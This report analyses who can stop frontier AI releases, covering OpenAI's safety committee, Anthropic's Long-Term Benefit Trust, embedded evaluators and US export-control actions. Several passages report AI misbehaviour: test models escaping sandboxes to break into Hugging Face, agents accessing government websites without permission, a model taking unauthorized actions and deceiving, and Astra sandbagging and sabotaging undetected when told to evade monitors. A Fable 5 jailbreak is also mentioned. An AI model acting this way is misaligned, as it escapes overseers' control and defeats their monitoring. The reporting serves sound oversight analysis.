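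Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee has influenced releases at all. He was under oath and had first-hand knowledge, though OpenAI had called him as a witness and his answer helped its case. Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI, relied on the testimony when it rated the company compliant with its promise that the SSC could halt releases. The testimony also makes it less likely that OpenAI's promises will "just be the words on paper", a possibility that Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, had raised with O'Brien.

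Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, when, for how long, or why. It is also unclear whether any model changed as a result, since a company can use a delay to fix a problem or just to finish paperwork. Confidentiality is a good reason not to describe a weakness that attackers could exploit, but a much weaker reason to withhold a simple count, which Kolter eventually gave in open court.

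His testimony also predates the Astra delays, which began in August 2026, and he seems to have said little about them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) reported in September that Kolter had made no public comment on OpenAI's recent security incidents and that the company had not answered questions about his position.

### The August slowdown

OpenAI was already under pressure when it began to worry about Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and it disclosed the incident on 21 July.

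OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the incident, but the incident still delayed Astra because the two-week training pause that followed covered part of Astra's training. OpenAI used the pause to isolate its test systems better and add monitoring.

On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that after internal tests it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI promised more testing before any release and slower development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it planned to delay the release. The official's wording suggests OpenAI had made the decision before it told the government.

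On 18 August OpenAI said that it had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, and that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, a substantial burden for a company short of computing power. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety work. He also told a newsletter that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

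Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign. She thought "pacing" should mean giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, whether it does so voluntarily or because it has to. In August, OpenAI appeared to be acting voluntarily. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the company was making a legitimate effort but suggested that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. The possibility of further resignations may put more pressure on a chief executive than a committee that meets in private does.

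The only role OpenAI publicly gave the SSC that summer seems to have been overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face incident. Not For Private Gain considered this role appropriate, but could not establish whether the committee had heard about the models' earlier escapes from their test environments or had any part in the decisions that led to the attack. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it, but the committee could have disagreed only if it had been told.

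### GPT-6 Astra goes out

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after first saying publicly that the model might be Critical.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI reported that Astra, working with expert testers, had found flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that opening a web page gave the attacker control of the computer. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. On an internal set of 20 recent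 flaws in a browser component, it found and used two more that nobody had known about.

OpenAI's case for releasing such a model addressed harm from malicious users and harm from the model acting on its own. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test how the models acted on their own, OpenAI gave both very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests when running without its usual protections, and Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

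Astra was a clear step backwards in one respect, how well OpenAI could monitor it. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid secret messages in its reasoning, and stressed that the worrying results came mostly from tests in which testers had asked for the bad behaviour. It released Astra with monitoring on every task that used tools.

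A careful reviewer might reasonably have approved this model or asked for another month. The framework was little help because OpenAI had not yet written down what safeguards a Critical model needed. Somebody had to judge whether better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring, and an independent committee's opinion would have been valuable.

Like OpenAI's post two days earlier, the launch-day overview doesn't mention the SSC. It summarises the system card in seven points, which cover capabilities, resistance to misuse, alignment and monitoring but not who approved the release. The system card is the natural place to record an approval, which would take only one dated sentence.

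According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it "in the coming days". If the committee had to approve the launch, it had to do so before those first organisations got access.

### GPT-6.1 Astra stays in

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). In other words, it was too willing to take unauthorized actions to finish a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, added that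 it was also more prone to deception than earlier models.

The reports differ on whether OpenAI had postponed the model or abandoned it. An Associated Press story in Newsday, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), called it a delay, while Parks and Jackson wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had "chosen not to release" it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It has said that its stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases, again attributing the pace to its own rules and not to any action by the SSC.

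OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before the GPT-6.1 announcement, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by getting into government websites without permission. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It had paused training at least twice in about two months, and it announced both pauses as its own decisions.

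Jackson called the GPT-6.1 decision "seemingly unilateral" and gave OpenAI credit for it, but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, made a similar point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He welcomed the decision, but said outsiders needed a way to find out how OpenAI made such choices, and that they should not depend solely on a voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

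These comments treat the decision as management's alone. That may be right, but OpenAI has a committee with a legally backed power to stop releases, and the company did not say whether it had consulted the committee, even though it had an obvious chance to do so.

### Does the committee have the final say?

According to 凤凰网, the SSC has the final say over the release of OpenAI's new models, including GPT-6 Astra. If so, the committee approved that launch, or at least chose not to stop it. But the article gives no date, vote or document, and it seems to be based on other outlets' reporting. The same week, the OpenAI Foundation described the committee's role more vaguely, writing that the SSC "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI".

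OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 credits the safety staff, but it doesn't contradict the article. If Jain's team found the problem and management agreed to drop the launch, the SSC had nothing left to decide. A company with a working safety process should stop most bad launches this way. The SSC's power might still have helped, because managers are less likely to push a doubtful model forward if they expect a committee to block it.

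Jain explained what was wrong with GPT-6.1, and the Associated Press attributed the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. Neither said who formally decided to delay the model. Under the Preparedness Framework, that would be the chief executive or someone he names. The SSC could have privately asked for the delay and left the announcement to management. There is no evidence that Paul Christiano, who had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier, influenced the decision.

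### What a delay can and can't show

A public delay is weak evidence that the SSC used its power, because delays have many other possible causes. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, an OpenAI spokesperson said Astra was late because the company had paused everything after the Hugging Face incident and then taken extra time to make sure the launch was safe. The pause would have delayed Astra even if every reviewer had been satisfied with the model. Governments can also slow a launch, as the US government did with GPT-5.6. A company may also delay a model for commercial reasons and describe the delay as caution, although nothing suggests that here.

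The committee can hold up a model without the public noticing, because OpenAI often doesn't announce launch dates in advance. If OpenAI planned to release a model in March and the committee asked for two more weeks of tests, customers would see only a launch in April. Kolter's two formal requests might both have caused delays of this kind. The number of delays OpenAI announces is therefore a poor measure of how active the committee is.

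To credit a delay to the SSC, an outsider would need evidence linking the two, such as minutes, a dated request, or a member's statement naming the model. The evidence would also need to show that the committee made its request before management decided to wait, because a later request would only be agreement. The strongest evidence would be a launch that management wanted and the committee stopped. No such case is public, and Kolter's testimony that he met no pushback suggests there may not have been one by May 2026.

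OpenAI could fill this gap without revealing anything dangerous. Not For Private Gain asked it to disclose, in its first annual report on its mission, when and how the SSC had required safeguards or delayed a model. A table listing the model, the date of the request and the date it was resolved would be enough, without technical details.

### Alleged breaches of OpenAI's own policy

An accusation that OpenAI violated its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, doesn't imply that it bypassed the SSC. A release the SSC approved can still violate the framework, for instance if the committee accepted weaker safeguards than the framework requires. And because the framework doesn't require the SSC's approval, a release can comply fully even if the committee never saw the model.

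The best-known accusation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had launched it without safeguards that the framework required for such a model. These safeguards were meant to prevent the model itself from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or hiding what it could do. Midas argued that this violated SB 53, the California law that penalises large developers for not following their own published safety frameworks.

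OpenAI denied this. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber skills with the ability to work independently for long periods. According to its tests and internal experts, including SAG, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to do harm on its own. But OpenAI both wrote the rule and decided what it meant when a strict reading would have delayed a product. If the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have amended the framework before the launch. That would have taken little effort, and customers and regulators would have known which rule applied. The complaint deserves to be taken seriously, but it remains an allegation.

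None of this shows that the SSC was left out of the decision to release GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's defence relied on SAG, which answers to management, and Midas complained about missing safeguards, not a missing approval. Even if Midas is right that OpenAI breached its policy, the committee may have signed off on the release. The framework's text and the test results could settle whether there was a breach, but only a record of the committee's decision could settle whether it signed off.

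A complaint like Midas's may be harder to bring now. Since May 2026 OpenAI has relied on its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the Californian law, and Not For Private Gain called that document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework provides for stopping development of a Critical model, outside testing, and rules on models used only inside the company. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such stopping rule, says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and largely covers models released to others. OpenAI could therefore break some of the Preparedness Framework's more demanding promises without risking a fine for breaking its published framework.

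Not For Private Gain also objected that OpenAI had still not updated the Preparedness Framework for Critical models, so it was improvising Astra's safeguards instead of applying standards set beforehand. The objection seems fair, though the breach looks less serious than releasing a Critical model with no special protection. OpenAI did slow development, strengthen its safeguards and publish its reasons, which is largely what the framework was meant to make it do.

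The failures behind the Hugging Face incident may have been more dangerous than either of these. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors for models' reasoning were not running during the tests involved, even though it had stressed the importance of monitoring models used internally. But the SSC had no release to approve, because those models were still inside the company.

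## Oversight without a release veto at Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's SSC, which can halt a release on its own authority. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide when to release a model. The board of directors can overrule them, and a separate group of trustees elects most of the board. Since October 2026, Anthropic has also let six outside evaluators work in its offices and publish their findings, but they can't block a release.

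### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, like OpenAI Group, is a public benefit corporation. By default, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of such a company. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this pushes directors towards stockholders' financial interests, and it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that most of its directors would answer to someone else. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove directors.

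Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the trustees; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's SSC. The membership has since changed, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, is among those who joined later.

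Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so management can't vote them out. Management has some influence over the choice, because the trustees select new members "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company said when Cuéllar joined. Trustees have no financial stake in the company.

The Trust elects four of the board's seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an outline from early October. Three of those seats belonged to Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and White House deputy chief of staff; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth was empty. It was probably Jay Kreps's seat, since he was on the board when Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment but is not on the October list. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the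 chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected.

The vacancy left the board with three directors appointed by the Trust and three others, and the chief executive breaks ties. Until the trustees filled the seat, their directors could not outvote management even if all three agreed.

None of the three is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, but Narasimhan's experience is still relevant. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he is used to a regulator that can block a product.

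### How stockholders can change the arrangement

In 2023, Anthropic expected most changes to the Trust to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. Because it considered the Trust an experiment that might need fixing, it also included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the Trust gains more board seats.

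Outsiders cannot easily tell how large a majority the override requires. loops found no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which lets the Trust's stock become ordinary stock only if the Trust agrees. The override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which is private.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October for a planned sale of shares to the public, keeps the Trust's right to elect a majority of the board. It also creates a single Class F share for a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees other than the founders get Class E stock, which votes only on certain limited matters.

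Outside investors can't outvote the founders on general matters, which protects Anthropic from stockholders who want faster launches. But by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In that case, the trustees could win a serious dispute with Dario Amodei only if enough employees refused to side with him. Anthropic's employees may well care more about safety than most, but many presumably own stock too. Mowshowitz also expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

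### Who approves a release

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report sets out the dangers of the company's models and explains whether their benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any release that depends on it.

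| Decision | Chief executive and RSO | Board | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Risk Report and related releases | Decide | Learns afterwards | Learns afterwards |
| Risk Report that leans heavily on comparison with rivals | Approve | Must approve | Must approve |
| Change to the policy | Propose | Approves | Gives advice |

The policy therefore doesn't require the board or the Trust to consent to an ordinary release. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy still doesn't require a vote by the board or the trustees.

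The exception in the middle row concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. Anthropic might argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk if rivals already sell models that are about as dangerous. It takes this argument seriously because it thinks that if one careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. When the argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

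This is the closest the trustees come to a veto, but they approve only a report, rather than the launch itself. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the comparison with rivals played a major role, but the RSO interprets the policy, so management probably makes that judgement. GovAI described the trigger in version 3.0 as a decision "partly based" on marginal risk, which would cover more cases. Either Anthropic has since narrowed the trigger or GovAI was paraphrasing. The board need only consult the Trust before deleting the clause, although the trustees could respond by replacing directors.

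The trustees have a more reliable right to information. They can demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and they must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, but it can launch a model without waiting for them.

If Anthropic broke its own policy, the board would be more likely to find out than the public. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the board gets a summary every quarter. The company must promptly tell the board about a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public. A third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures. At least 200 employees see each final Risk Report without redactions, which makes it harder for management to hide a bad one.

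### How the trustees could stop a launch

The trustees can't give orders to management, so to stop an ordinary release they would have to hear about it in time and then work through the board. Anthropic regularly briefs them on training, test results and safeguards, so a new model shouldn't surprise them, but they receive formal notice of a decision only after the chief executive and the RSO have made it.

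The trustees could then ask the directors they elected to call a vote. If all seven seats were filled and four directors favoured stopping the launch, this might take a day or two. But the directors don't have to do what the trustees want. They owe duties to the company, and they might believe the chief executive.

If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them. The formal steps might take a few days, since only the Trust holds Class T stock and it probably wouldn't need a general stockholders' meeting. But finding people willing to join a board during a dispute with its chief executive would probably take weeks, and the new directors would then need time to understand the evidence. Anthropic could release the model in the meantime.

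Finally, the new board would have to enforce its order. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but he soon returned. Anthropic's founders would have their own votes and might have the employees' support. The Trust could plausibly stop a launch that is a few months away, or one that its directors already doubt. It is poorly suited to stopping a launch due next week, and Anthropic didn't design it to do so. In 2023 the company wrote that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

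### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The first six evaluators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced their access on 15 October. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who can publish their conclusions.

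METR's team has Anthropic hardware and desks. It can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's risk reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

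METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI was speeding up AI research at the company. It discloses that Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, reveal that there were redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

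Readers therefore know what METR concluded but can't check most of its reasons. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. A second group of outside experts would be most useful when the evidence is this unclear.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Altman made a similar promise of employee-like access on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these principles included time for the company to fix problems before anyone published them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

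| Evaluator | Host | Subject | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Catastrophic risks, including automated AI research | Its own reports, with redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports, with redactions |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
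| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings, subject to redactions and delays |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | One report, on released models only |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete set of terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can ask for redactions of its intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC),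 which will also receive the unredacted report.

Apollo Research, which specialises in models that deceive their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes other terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

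METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies and test versions of the model saved at different stages. Goodfire's role is less like an audit. It will help OpenAI's researchers debug and monitor training, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work. Under the terms the companies and evaluators have described, none of the four could delay a release.

### The critics and the replies

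Many researchers thought OpenAI had promised more than it delivered. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. No assessor can read the company's Slack messages, where staff might mention problems that never reach a formal document.

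OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both replies are reasonable, but the access still falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether OpenAI intends to keep the promise.

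Anthropic's arrangement gives more access but has drawn a harsher objection. A month before METR's access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff and too many personal ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for a government, so a bank cannot revoke their authority.

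Gyges is right about authority. The objection about staff is weaker than it was, since METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, though six people is still a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but these conditions don't cover friendships. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to step aside from an audit, but AI safety is a small field, and a rule that strict would exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work.

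Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, management decides on releases, and no outside body other than a government is publicly known to have a veto. Google's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework allowed general release of a model that had reached a danger threshold only after an internal governance body judged the safety case adequate. Meta's 2025 framework left release decisions to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. In its 2025 framework, xAI planned to make members of its own staff responsible for particular risks.

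Directors at any company, including these, could in principle intervene. This would be difficult at Meta because Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and holds a majority of the stockholder votes.

Outsiders get some information about developers' internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests in early 2026 of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge, at least on a small scale. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could publish, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to launches.

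### Can publicity do the work of a veto?

A company has a reason to behave better beforehand if it knows outsiders will publish their findings. Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public, and all the leading developers need customers, recruits and governments that tolerate them. METR's November assessment had most of the best evidence removed, but it still prompted calls for new regulation of AI systems that build their successors, NPR reported. Publicity can also lead a company to correct its arguments. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in the ways its review anticipated.

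Evaluators inside a company can also find problems earlier than a committee that reviews only launches. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

The main weakness of these reviews is that they can arrive too late. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, a month after the date of the version it covered. Its review of the automated research section came out on 8 May, more than two months after February ended. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that the model was Critical. A reviewer who met Anthropic's 30-day target would have commented four weeks after that launch. A late report can still improve the next model, but it can't help once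 weights have been published or an attack has happened.

Under its terms, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which makes the problem worse. These include a model that is a week from its first release, so Transluce could not warn the public about it before launch.

Publicity therefore restrains a company's general conduct reasonably well, but only weakly restrains any single launch. A government can act on a single launch, as the United States did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The obvious remedy is to send the findings to someone who can act on them before launch. Transluce's pilot partly does this by sending the SSC its unredacted report, but the published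 terms don't require OpenAI to wait for that report before releasing anything.

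## Government powers to stop a release in the United States, the European Union and China

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models it had just released, and two weeks later persuaded OpenAI to limit the initial release of one of its models. Both actions came within a month of an executive order that disclaimed any power to license AI models. The European Union has had the legal power to take a model off its market since August 2026, and China requires developers to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public.

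### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified way to measure how well AI models can hack, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, sets that threshold after consulting other officials.

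The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, and give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners receive it.

Under another clause, none of this can be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A developer can therefore refuse to take part, or take part and launch on day 31 without waiting for an answer. Formally, the government can only advise, although it can draw on classified knowledge that private evaluators lack. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have gone further, because the order invokes no statute that would support a licensing system and the courts would quickly have blocked one.

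The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that major developers might decline to join, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The threshold also depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerously good at biology but poor at hacking would not be covered.

OpenAI supported the order but wanted a different evaluator. *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) reported that the company preferred CAISI, the Commerce Department's civilian testing body, to the NSA. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, also wondered when a model would reach the threshold. A launch would be hard to plan without knowing that.

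### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg story, reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

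The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Officials probably wanted that result. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that in its first call, the government had simply asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company, in a private "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for particular exports because a foreign military intelligence service might obtain them. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict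 sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Using this power against an AI model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

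Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the Commerce Department's likely reply that access arguably gives away some of a model's technology, because a foreign company can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The department's position looks weak because people can also reverse-engineer compiled software, yet the export rules don't treat giving it to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

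The military-intelligence rule also fitted badly, because it applies to a list of countries that includes China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it objected to a worldwide ban on that ground, which had no precedent.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never decide whether they were lawful. The letter had worked without a ruling because disobeying it risked prosecution and a lawsuit would probably have taken months. Even a company with a good legal case had strong reasons to comply first.

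### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter did not specify the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

US officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious the workaround was. Officials said it opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the results as a few minor, already known flaws. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could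 write the same exploit code.

Anthropic's version is more convincing because it names the models and the tests, while the officials were anonymous and gave no technical details. But Anthropic also has the most to lose, and an outsider would need Amazon's report to check its account. Amazon told Fox Business that it doesn't share the details of its security discussions with governments.

They also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and of not taking the request for fixes seriously. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test case for the new order. The source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. If the officials are right, the controls were partly a punishment for being uncooperative, not only a response to the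 model's danger.

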